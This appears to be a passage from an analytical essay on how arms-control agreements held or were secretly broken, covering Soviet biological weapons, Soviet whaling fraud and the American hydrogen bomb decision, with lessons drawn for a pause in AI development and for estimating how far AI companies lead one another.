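Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not holding talks. In November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova's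 *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). That agreement is much vaguer than a limit on warheads.

### What the lasting limits had in common

| | Naval limits | Test moratorium | DNA halt | Strategic arms limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Five states | Three states | Scientists in many countries | Two states |
| Duration | Nearly 15 years | Nearly 3 years | 7 months | Over 50 years, with gaps |
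| Ending | Two years' notice | Two days' notice | Planned conference | Expiry without a successor |
| Visibility of a breach | High for battleships | High for atmospheric tests; low for preparations | Low until publication | High for silos; lower for mobile missiles |
| Gain from breaking out | Large, after years of building | Better weapons within months | Scientific credit | More warheads, but little protection from retaliation |
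| Time to respond | Years | Two weeks underground; eight months in the atmosphere | No organised response | Months to years |
| Outside pressure | Cost and public support for disarmament | Fear of fallout | Fear of lawsuits and legislation | Cost and fear of nuclear war |

The two longest-lasting arrangements covered large objects that took years to build in decisive numbers, so a cheater could expect its rival to notice and catch up, as in the models of repeated play. Outside pressure helped start the test moratorium but was not enough to preserve it. Fallout had frightened people around the world, yet a Gallup poll in July 1961 found that Americans favoured testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library.

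The states that ended these limits also disliked where the limits left them. Japan no longer accepted a smaller fleet, Khrushchev's generals wanted to test, and Trump objected to a treaty that left China free to build. An agreement that kept B six months behind A indefinitely might fail for the same reason, even if both could verify it perfectly.

The number of parties has a more complicated effect than the table suggests. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and Kennedy hoped a test ban would isolate China. A third power can thus give two rivals a reason to cooperate while it is weak and a reason to stop once it is stronger.

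### The agreements nobody signed

These cases cannot show how often an agreement of a new kind would hold. If Coe and Vaynman are right, states mostly sign agreements that they can check easily or safely, and these are the easiest to keep. Suppose there are 100 possible agreements. Twenty are easy to check and would hold 90 per cent of the time, and 80 are hard to check and would hold 20 per cent of the time. If states sign all the easy ones and five of the hard ones, about 19 of the 25 will hold, a success rate of 76 per cent, but another hard one would still have only a 20 per cent chance. The record also omits limits that rivals never agreed on, such as a ban on the hydrogen bomb before its first test.

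An agreement that held may also have changed little, if the parties gave up only what they did not much want or moved the competition elsewhere. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) goes further, claiming that a century of such agreements has predictably put the United States at a disadvantage. Whether a treaty did so depends on what the country's rivals would have built without it. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made this comparison in the test ban debate and judged that the United States faced more risk without a ban.

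Coe and Vaynman's explanation has exceptions too. In 1958 the nuclear powers stopped testing before they had agreed on a system of inspection, perhaps because each could easily start again. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons that provided for no inspections, and then secretly broke it.

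## Secret defection: Biopreparat and the Soviet whaling fleets

The Soviet Union gave two days' notice before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961, and other countries could detect the explosions. But it secretly broke agreements on biological weapons and whaling. In both cases, more than a decade passed before anyone abroad had proof, although some had suspected much earlier.

### A ban without inspectors

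President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. That July, Britain had proposed a worldwide ban with on-site inspections. As Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators removed the inspections and a ban on research from the final text. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.

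At the end of 1971, while negotiators were finishing the text of the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology organisation. It actually answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The Soviet Union could explain employing thousands of microbiologists because it had a large industry making medicines, dietary supplements and protein from microbes. Biopreparat's scientists used genetic engineering to try to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics. Soviet institutes often did offensive research alongside defensive research, which the convention allowed.

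The programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants stood ready for war, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also published a long history of the programme in 2012. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff took part. That figure covers the whole programme, including the military laboratories.

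In Zilinskas's account, people who wanted something other than weapons played a large part in the decision to expand the biological weapons programme. By the late 1960s the programme had stagnated, and some officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West in genetic engineering. Colleagues credit him with saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the programme for years and wanted to save it. The Politburo left most military decisions to the General Staff, which agreed to the expansion.

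The documents on this decision are still secret. Zilinskas relies heavily on interviews with scientists who were too junior to attend the meetings, so their account of the motives may be incomplete.

### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

All the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings where officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found the briefings crude, but others may have believed them because they had few other sources of information.

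Nixon had let journalists watch the destruction of American stocks, but Soviet visitors were not satisfied. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that the American government was converting for cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had closed. But they may not have told others, and military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals win funds.

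American agencies encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false reports about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed on claims that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House learned of this only in 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year.

Researchers have changed their minds about how much harm the false reports did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that they "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that interviews with former officials and programme managers had convinced him the reports did not affect the decision to break the convention. He adds that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention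 them. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about what Soviet leaders believed in 1971.

If the treaty had included inspections, the United States could have used them to show that it was complying. This would have made it harder for the KGB to claim otherwise, though it would not have stopped Soviet officials who wanted the weapons anyway.

### An outbreak and a defector

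In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in the Urals city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them over part of the city and on to six villages. Soviet officials said people had fallen ill after eating contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected the plant. The Soviet explanation had some plausibility, because anthrax still killed about 3,500 domestic animals in the Soviet Union in 1960.

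Outsiders could not investigate properly until the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, published in 1994 by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. At least 66 people died, as did livestock farther south along the same line. By the time this proof came, 15 years after the outbreak, the Soviet Union had moved production to a plant in Kazakhstan.

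Western governments learned much more from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October 1989, though Zilinskas puts it in March. In March 1990 the United States and Britain asked the Soviet government to end the programme, and their leaders and diplomats raised it up to fifteen more times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied it existed, although Politburo papers show he knew about it.

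Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that there had been an offensive programme and promised to abolish it, but he did not remove the officials who had run it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, defected to the United States the same year and later described the programme in a memoir, *Biohazard*.

In September 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological facilities to visitors. Russian negotiators obstructed the follow-up talks, which ended without success in 1996. Western aid programmes gave outsiders access to the former Biopreparat sites, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to them in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again denies that an offensive programme ever existed. Other states know that the Soviet Union cheated, but they cannot verify that Russia has stopped.

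### Whales that nobody reported

In December 1946 the Soviet Union and 14 other states signed a convention to regulate whaling. The International Whaling Commission, which the convention created, limited catches and protected some species. Each state reported its own catch. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and left almost 180,000 of them out of their reports. Their figures show where the largest gaps were:

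| | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Antarctic sperm whales | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Antarctic fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All Antarctic whales | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| All North Pacific whales | 169,615 | 194,177 |

The fleets reported only about one in 18 of the humpbacks they killed in the Southern Hemisphere. They reported more fin whales than they caught, apparently because hunting fin whales was legal and the extra numbers made the totals believable.

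The Soviet Union began whaling in the Antarctic in the 1946–47 season, with Norwegians on board its factory ship for the first two seasons. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell 2011) reports that the illegal catches began in the third season, after the Norwegians had left. The timing is consistent with the idea that the Norwegians' presence had kept the crews honest, but it doesn't prove it, because the whaling convention also took effect that season, in November 1948.

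The Soviet government sent false whaling figures to the international statistics bureau and kept the true ones, which its planners and biologists needed, as state secrets. Dmitriy Tormosov, who worked on the ships as a biologist and inspector, saved more than 57,000 records of individual whales. Access to such records would have exposed the fraud at once.

### Why the plan rewarded cheating

Soviet planners gave each fleet a production target. Crews who met it earned a bonus of 25 per cent of their pay, and those who beat it by 20 per cent could earn 60 per cent. Planners often set the next season's target at the level the fleet had just reached, so a good season made the next target harder to meet. As whales became scarce, crews could meet their targets only by killing protected species, young animals and nursing mothers. In 1966, the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet missed its target even though 73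 per cent of the whales it killed were illegal catches.

Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets, but their superiors wanted the fleets both to obey the rules and to catch more whales. In 1968 the inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* received two telegrams at the same time. In one, a senior fisheries official called the illegal catches unacceptable, and in the other, officials suggested adding 12,000 tons to the plan. The inspectors warned the captains, who became careful and caught nothing for three days. The fleet soon went back to killing undersized whales and nursing mothers because it could not meet the plan without them.

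Scientists or whalers who asked about the illegal hunting were told that every other country was doing the same, and that any whale they spared would only enrich a capitalist. The claim about other countries was at least partly true of Japan. From 1999, a Japanese scientist and a former whaling station manager described how Japanese land stations had routinely falsified the length and sex of sperm whales. They also found false catch records for Bryde's whales, some from after the commission's ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. Another researcher estimated that Japanese factory fleets had each left several hundred baleen whales out of their reports. Nobody has found Japanese cheating on the Soviet scale, though Ivashchenko and Clapham caution that its full extent is unclear.

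### Suspicion without an accusation

Rival whalers suspected the Soviet fleets within a few years. Before the commission met in Moscow in 1954, the British whaling owner H. K. Salvesen tried to persuade others to boycott the meeting. Soviet delegates were then voting for lower catch limits, and at meetings in 1960 Norwegian whalers offered the cynical explanation that the Soviet Union supported the rules because only its competitors obeyed them.

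Scientific evidence followed. Three experts whom the commission had asked to assess whale numbers found that every country's figures except the Soviet Union's showed a day's hunting yielding fewer and smaller whales. Alexey Solyanik, a famous Soviet whaling captain, told one of the three that they "should not waste too much time" on the Soviet figures, and they left most of them out. In 1963 the commission recorded a very sharp rise in humpback deaths south of Australia. Two years later the biologist R. G. Chittleborough reported that two tags fired into humpbacks, both returned by Soviet fleets, had been labelled as coming from a sperm whale and a fin whale.

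Nobody made a formal accusation. Norway feared that the Soviet Union would leave, and that no agreement would then be possible. The convention also had no procedure for reporting another country's violations. In the simple repeated game, A punishes a breach as soon as it discovers one. But the whaling nations preferred an agreement that included a suspected cheat to no agreement, so they would not have punished the cheating even if they had been surer of it.

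The false figures also led the commission to make worse decisions. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed many undersized female sperm whales but reported large numbers of males. The commission concluded that whalers were killing too many males, and lowered the minimum legal size from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards the smaller females, which the Soviet fleets had already depleted. Waiting for better information is a poor strategy when one party supplies false information. A pause in AI development would face this problem if developers reported their own safety results and nobody checked them.

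### Observers on the ships

In 1954 Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships, but the scheme began only in 1972. The Soviet Union did much to delay it. Its delegates refused to discuss the scheme while some whaling nations were outside the convention, and then refused until governments had ratified their shares of the catch. Later they wanted larger shares first. They also said that observers on Soviet ships should come only from communist countries.

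A secret Soviet report from the 1961–62 season helps to explain this. It estimated that Soviet fleets killed 60 per cent of their Antarctic whales in breach of the rules, and that they would lose those catches if international inspectors came aboard.

Large-scale cheating stopped when the observers arrived. A shortage of whales cannot fully explain this, because in 1971–72, the last season without observers, the Soviet Antarctic fleets took more than twice their quota, plus over 11,000 sperm whales that the quota did not cover.

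The scheme still had a serious flaw, because the Soviet Union and Japan observed each other's ships while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Japanese observers knew about some of the illegal catches and helped to hide them, while other observers missed what was happening. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes catcher boats radioing the factory ship so that the crew could distract the observer and cut up a whale beyond recognition, which took about half an hour. The Soviet fleets illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year. Rival AI developers who inspected each other would have a similar reason to look away if both were breaking the rules, or if one were the other's supplier.

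The last Soviet whaling fleet stopped in 1987. In Berzin's memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, the editors describe how Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to Yeltsin, revealed the fraud to a conference of 1,500 scientists in November 1993. Tormosov and other Soviet biologists then used the records they had kept to replace most of the false figures for the Southern Hemisphere.

### How long each breach stayed hidden

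The detection lag depends on how much evidence counts as discovery:

| | Biological weapons | Whaling |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the breach | March 1975 | 1948–49 season |
| Strong signs visible abroad | April 1979, after 4 years | 1963–65, after about 15 years |
| Proof from an insider | October 1989, after 14½ years | November 1993, after 45 years |
| Official admission | 1992, after about 17 years | November 1993, after 45 years |
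| What gave it away | An accident and a defector | Falling whale numbers, two tags and a change of government |

In the earlier example of the detection-lag condition, restraint broke down at a lag of seven periods. If a period is a year, even the shorter lag to proof here, 14½ years, is about twice that. Other governments had no regular way to detect defection, so they relied on accidents and insiders. The whaling fraud came to light only after the industry had shut down and the state that ran it had dissolved.

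If the biological weapons programme had employed 65,000 people throughout those 14½ years, it would have had one defector with Pasechnik's knowledge in about 940,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would have one every 940 years. The comparison is very rough, since most of the 65,000 knew little about the programme's purpose. Soviet citizens also could not easily travel or speak to foreigners, whereas employees of an American company can resign and call a journalist. But a small project in a closed state might stay secret for as long as necessary, unless outsiders could monitor its chips or electricity use.

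### What the cheaters gained

The biological weapons would have been of limited use against the United States, the country Soviet planners feared most. Soviet bombers could not deliver them to any part of it except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had put them on intercontinental missiles. Europe and China were within reach. Former scientists in the programme thought the General Staff might have used contagious diseases against the survivors of a nuclear war. In 1990, after almost two decades of genetic engineering, the stockpile still contained only conventional strains. Secrecy also reduced their value, because a state cannot deter an enemy with weapons it denies having.

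The United States lost little by complying. It had given up its own biological weapons before the treaty existed, partly because it saw little military use for them, and it still had nuclear weapons. It and its allies would have been badly prepared for a biological attack, but none came. The Soviet programme's known victims were Soviet citizens, including those in Sverdlovsk and, as Zilinskas reports, people who died of smallpox after the virus escaped from the Aral Sea test site in the early 1970s.

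The Soviet whaling fleets gained a larger share of the catch by cheating. In 1962–63 they took almost 34 per cent of the Antarctic total, measured in a unit based on the oil in a blue whale, although they had agreed to take 20 per cent. It is less clear whether they made money. Two historians calculated that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it, but they used the false catch figures. Internal reports suggest that the large fleets were profitable until the end of the 1960s, though Soviet planners set the prices. Crews often took only the blubber and discarded the rest. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* argues that the whaling lacked the economic logic usually behind poaching.

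Other countries lost much more from the whaling than from the secret weapons. Humpback numbers fell so low that whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand had to close. Some of the damage may be permanent, and punishment in 1993 would not have reversed it. The Soviet fleets probably killed most of the remaining right whales in the eastern North Pacific, where only about 30 survive.

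### Would inspections have been enough?

Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that, without effective monitoring, some cheating will always occur in an industry that exploits a common resource. The effect of the observers and the Soviet effort to keep them away both support this conclusion. It is less secure for other agreements. The United States and Britain could also have broken the Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors noticing, and Soviet intelligence never located the secret American programme it had warned of. Biopreparat and the Soviet whaling fleets are famous because they cheated, so these two cases cannot show how often unverified agreements fail or how many breaches have never come to light.

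More encouragingly, the Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale for decades in both cases and still gained no decisive advantage. This was due more to the limits of what biological weapons and whaling could achieve than to any safeguard in the agreements. The other great powers had nuclear weapons, and no amount of whale oil could have threatened them. If secret work on AI could give B lasting control over A, even a one-year delay in detecting it might be too long.

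The small gains are also a reason for pessimism. The models of restraint treat each side as a single player who cheats if the country gains enough. In the Soviet cases, much of the benefit went to particular groups. Whaling crews earned bonuses, officials met their targets, and biologists got money for their laboratories. Even if companies A and B agreed to wait, and waiting was clearly best for both, a research team inside B might carry on in secret because its budget and its members' careers depended on the work.

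## The American nuclear lead and the hydrogen bomb decision

A government that cannot see into a rival's laboratories has to guess how far ahead or behind it is. American leaders had to guess about German work on nuclear weapons during the Second World War and Soviet work afterward. The records are unusually complete, and they include a secret debate over whether the United States was far enough ahead that it could choose not to build the hydrogen bomb.

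### The race against Germany

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get a bomb first, and their warnings helped persuade President Roosevelt to build one. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Roosevelt acted out of "false fear" of a German effort that did not exist. Germany did have a research programme, but in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war.

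In late November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left there and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. German scientists had not yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi had achieved in Chicago two years earlier.

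The Americans continued the bomb project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted more proof, and Alsos kept searching until it found the last German experimental reactor in April 1945. By then the project's target was Japan. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944, before anyone had read the Strasbourg papers, that they might use the bomb there. The project was also on its way to costing about $2 billion, and its leaders expected a weapon within months.

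The United States started its atomic bomb project for fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and continued it after learning that Germany was far behind. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up its bomb project. He later recalled that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan.

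### The monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. In June 1946 its delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, offered to give up this monopoly in stages. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants, and inspect all other nuclear facilities. No state could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for a violation.

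The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control was working. Five days after the plan was presented, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, and work out the controls separately.

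Either order of steps would have left one side exposed if the other stopped halfway. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories and abandon its own bomb project while the United States kept its weapons. Even after disarming, the Americans would have known how to build a bomb and the Soviets would not. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed with no way to tell whether anyone else was building a bomb.

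Moscow had other reasons to refuse. It expected the United States and its allies to hold a majority in the new authority, and foreign inspectors would have seen how weak the country was after the war. Stalin had begun an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, so he might have refused whatever the sequence of steps. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

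The monopoly then ended sooner than most officials expected. According to York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, most American atomic scientists had estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Yet the news shocked nearly everyone in Washington, because officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and thought the Soviet Union was technologically backward. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

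### Whether to build the "Super"

One proposed response was a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. A fission bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light ones. Adding cheap fuel can make a hydrogen bomb more powerful. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission told the president that they could not make the final decision themselves.

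They had first asked their scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), dated 30 October, gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The eight members present all opposed such an effort, but they recommended making more fission material, developing smaller bombs for the battlefield and testing "boosters", which use a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient.

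The members disagreed about what to promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the Super, which they feared could become "a weapon of genocide". They hoped this example would help limit war. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used the Super anyway, the large American stock of fission bombs would be enough for retaliation.

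Fermi and Isidor Rabi attached a separate opinion. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge would not need inspectors, because a country could not be sure its design worked without exploding it, and other countries would probably detect the test. An American aircraft had picked up debris from the first Soviet fission test weeks before.

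On the detection-lag condition, the pledge would have made the decisive step of a breach visible almost at once, although preparations could have stayed secret. The United States would then have needed time to build its own Super, and its fission stockpile was meant to protect it in the meantime. The committee also expected that a workable design might take many tests, which would have given more warning, but the first full American test succeeded.

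President Truman never considered this option, and Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain it further. The failure of the Baruch Plan was part of the reason. Oppenheimer, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had shaped the original American proposal and then watched the Soviet Union reject it. Oppenheimer warned a colleague that the government would take too long to approve any arms-control plan less strict than the existing one.

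Acheson could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint, and Bundy agrees that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason to expect it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be "intolerable". Some supporters of the bomb disliked it as much as its opponents did. Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes the chemist Harold Urey, who was "very unhappy" to conclude that the United States should build it, but thought that deliberately losing the arms race would mean losing the country's liberties.

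Truman also wanted to decide before a public debate began, and newspapers had started to report on the issue. On 31 January 1950 he met Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, they all nodded, and he said the United States had no choice. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two courses he was offered, racing to build the weapon or renouncing it unilaterally, but should have asked for a third.

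That third course had a deadline, because a ban on testing hydrogen bombs could prevent their development only if it began before the first test. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, privately urged Acheson to seek such a ban. Acheson would not try to change a plan with so much momentum, and the test went ahead that November.

### York's counterfactual

Lewis Strauss, the commissioner who first pressed for the Super, later claimed that following Oppenheimer's advice would have left the United States at the mercy of the Soviet Union. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tested this claim in his 1975 article and in a book, *The Advisors*. He assumed that the United States renounced the Super in 1950 but continued its other weapons work, and that the Soviet Union did not follow its example. He also assumed that the United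 States would start a crash programme when it detected the Soviet test in August 1953 of a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion.

| First test | What happened | York's "most probable" alternative | York's "worst plausible" alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviet bomb of about 400 kilotons, partly fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
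| American hydrogen bomb of several megatons | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb of several megatons | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the Soviet Union would have tested a true hydrogen bomb about five months before the United States. In the case York thought more likely, the United States would still have tested first. He thought a five-month gap would be meaningless, because building many weapons after a first test usually takes several years and the United States had more production capacity. The United States also had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union in 1955.

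York's more optimistic dates depend on the idea that American success helped the Soviet Union. The 1952 test showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and he thought its fallout might have given them clues about how it worked. If so, the United States shortened its own lead by racing. But Soviet scientists later claimed they had bungled their analysis of the fallout, and historians still disagree about where the Soviet scientists got the crucial idea of using radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel.

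In *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, published in Scientific American, the historian of science Gennady Gorelik compares three explanations. German Goncharov, a veteran of the Soviet programme, believed that a huge American explosion in March 1954 sent his colleagues back to an old report from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Thomas Reed, an American weapons designer, suspected a second spy. Gorelik thinks that Andrei Sakharov, the physicist behind the 1953 bomb, worked out the idea independently. If Gorelik is right, American restraint might not have delayed the Soviet bomb at all, and York's worst case becomes the more likely one.

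The American dates are uncertain too. In 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the design that worked, during the final calculations for an experiment that the government had added in response to the first Soviet bomb. York assumed that a later crash programme would find it just as quickly, helped by better computers and the booster research. If that programme had succeeded two years after his latest date, the Soviet Union could have been almost two and a half years ahead, and the United States would have depended on its fission weapons for much longer.

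Bundy finds York's technical case persuasive but thinks it ignores politics. A president who had renounced the weapon and then watched the Soviet Union test one would have suffered enormous political damage, even if the country was safe. Similarly, even if an AI developer could fall behind for a year without serious harm, its investors or government might not let it.

### What Sakharov thought restraint would have achieved

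In his memoirs, Sakharov wrote that Stalin and his circle would have continued work on the hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did. He wrote that they would have seen any American halt as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness. Either way, they would have guarded against a trap and exploited any mistake as soon as they could.

Soviet documents support him on one point. Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), writes that Fuchs gave a Soviet agent detailed material on the American Super in March 1948. Soviet leaders took it as evidence that the United States might be close to major advances. On 10 June, 16 months before Oppenheimer's committee met, they ordered their weapons laboratory to study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. Yet York notes that American work on the Super had low priority at the time and had produced no practical result. The Soviet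 Union was responding to an American effort much smaller than it believed, as the United States had once responded to Germany's.

Sakharov's account is weaker evidence of how Stalin would have treated an offer. In 1950 he was a physicist in his twenties with no part in such decisions, and he wrote the account three decades later. He also shared the attitude he described. In the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he calls his position in the 1940s and 1950s "practically a mirror image" of that of Teller, the leading advocate of the American hydrogen bomb. Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* adds that he, like his American counterparts, justified his work by the danger of the other side having a monopoly.

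Sakharov's recollection weakens the case of Oppenheimer's majority, which hoped to lead by example. It weakens York's case much less, because York had already assumed that the Soviet Union would carry on. York admitted that restraint had much less than an even chance of leading to a lasting agreement. He still thought a small risk was worth taking, because the agreement would have been so valuable and Stalin's and Truman's successors were more interested in arms control. Sakharov's argument also doesn't settle what would have happened to the Fermi–Rabi pledge. Under the pledge, the United States would have held back only as long as the Soviet Union did, so Stalin could not have exploited American restraint for long without revealing that he was doing so. The United States never proposed the pledge to Stalin, who might well have refused it.

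### How much the Americans could know

York compared the test dates with 25 years of hindsight. In January 1950 the Americans did not know when either country would succeed, or whether the weapon would work at all. Oppenheimer's committee gave the United States a better than even chance of building it within five years, and the Americans did so in three. The Soviet Union took six years, though the committee's majority had thought it "by no means certain" that it would succeed within ten.

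Secrecy left some advisers ignorant of their own country's strength as well. George Kennan, a senior State Department adviser on the question, did not know how many fission bombs the United States had or how powerful they were, so he could hardly judge whether they would be enough if the Soviet Union got the Super first. Truman asked only whether the Soviet Union could build the Super, not how soon it would do so or what it could achieve with it.

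Even after the tests, people disagreed about the size of the lead. If the Soviet bomb of August 1953 counts as a hydrogen bomb, the United States was about nine months ahead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) argues that it was only a large boosted fission bomb, and that the Soviet Union tested a design like the American one three years after the United States did. A government deciding whether it could safely pause for two years would reach opposite answers from the two figures.

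The advisers' best argument was that the United States could deter an attack with the fission bombs it already had, even if the Soviet Union built the Super first. This argument did not depend on any of these dates, and it relied on bombs that officials could count rather than on guesses about Soviet progress. In the earlier example, A would have a comparable reason for confidence only if it could protect itself against B's system after B had released it.

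## Slowing down alone in AI: the size of the lead and its cost

AI companies can buy access to their rivals' products and test them, whereas Truman's advisers could not examine a Soviet bomb. The companies therefore know roughly how far ahead they are in models already on sale. They know much less about the models rivals still keep in-house, so a company that slows down alone also risks those models being better than it expects.

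### How far ahead the leaders are

One way to measure a lead is to count the months between the leader's release of a model and a follower's release of one as capable. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI used in a late 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The analysis adds about two months, which is the writer's own estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

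Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November essay that leading American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Epoch found that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

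The choice of starting date can double the measured lead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. In October, the company said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. For that skill, the lead was roughly eight months counting from when Anthropic first had the models, but only four counting from their general release.

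American companies are closer to each other, "rarely more than a few months apart" in Amodei's words. Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* gives scores that Google published in November from an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57. These points don't convert directly into months, and not all three models were their company's strongest.

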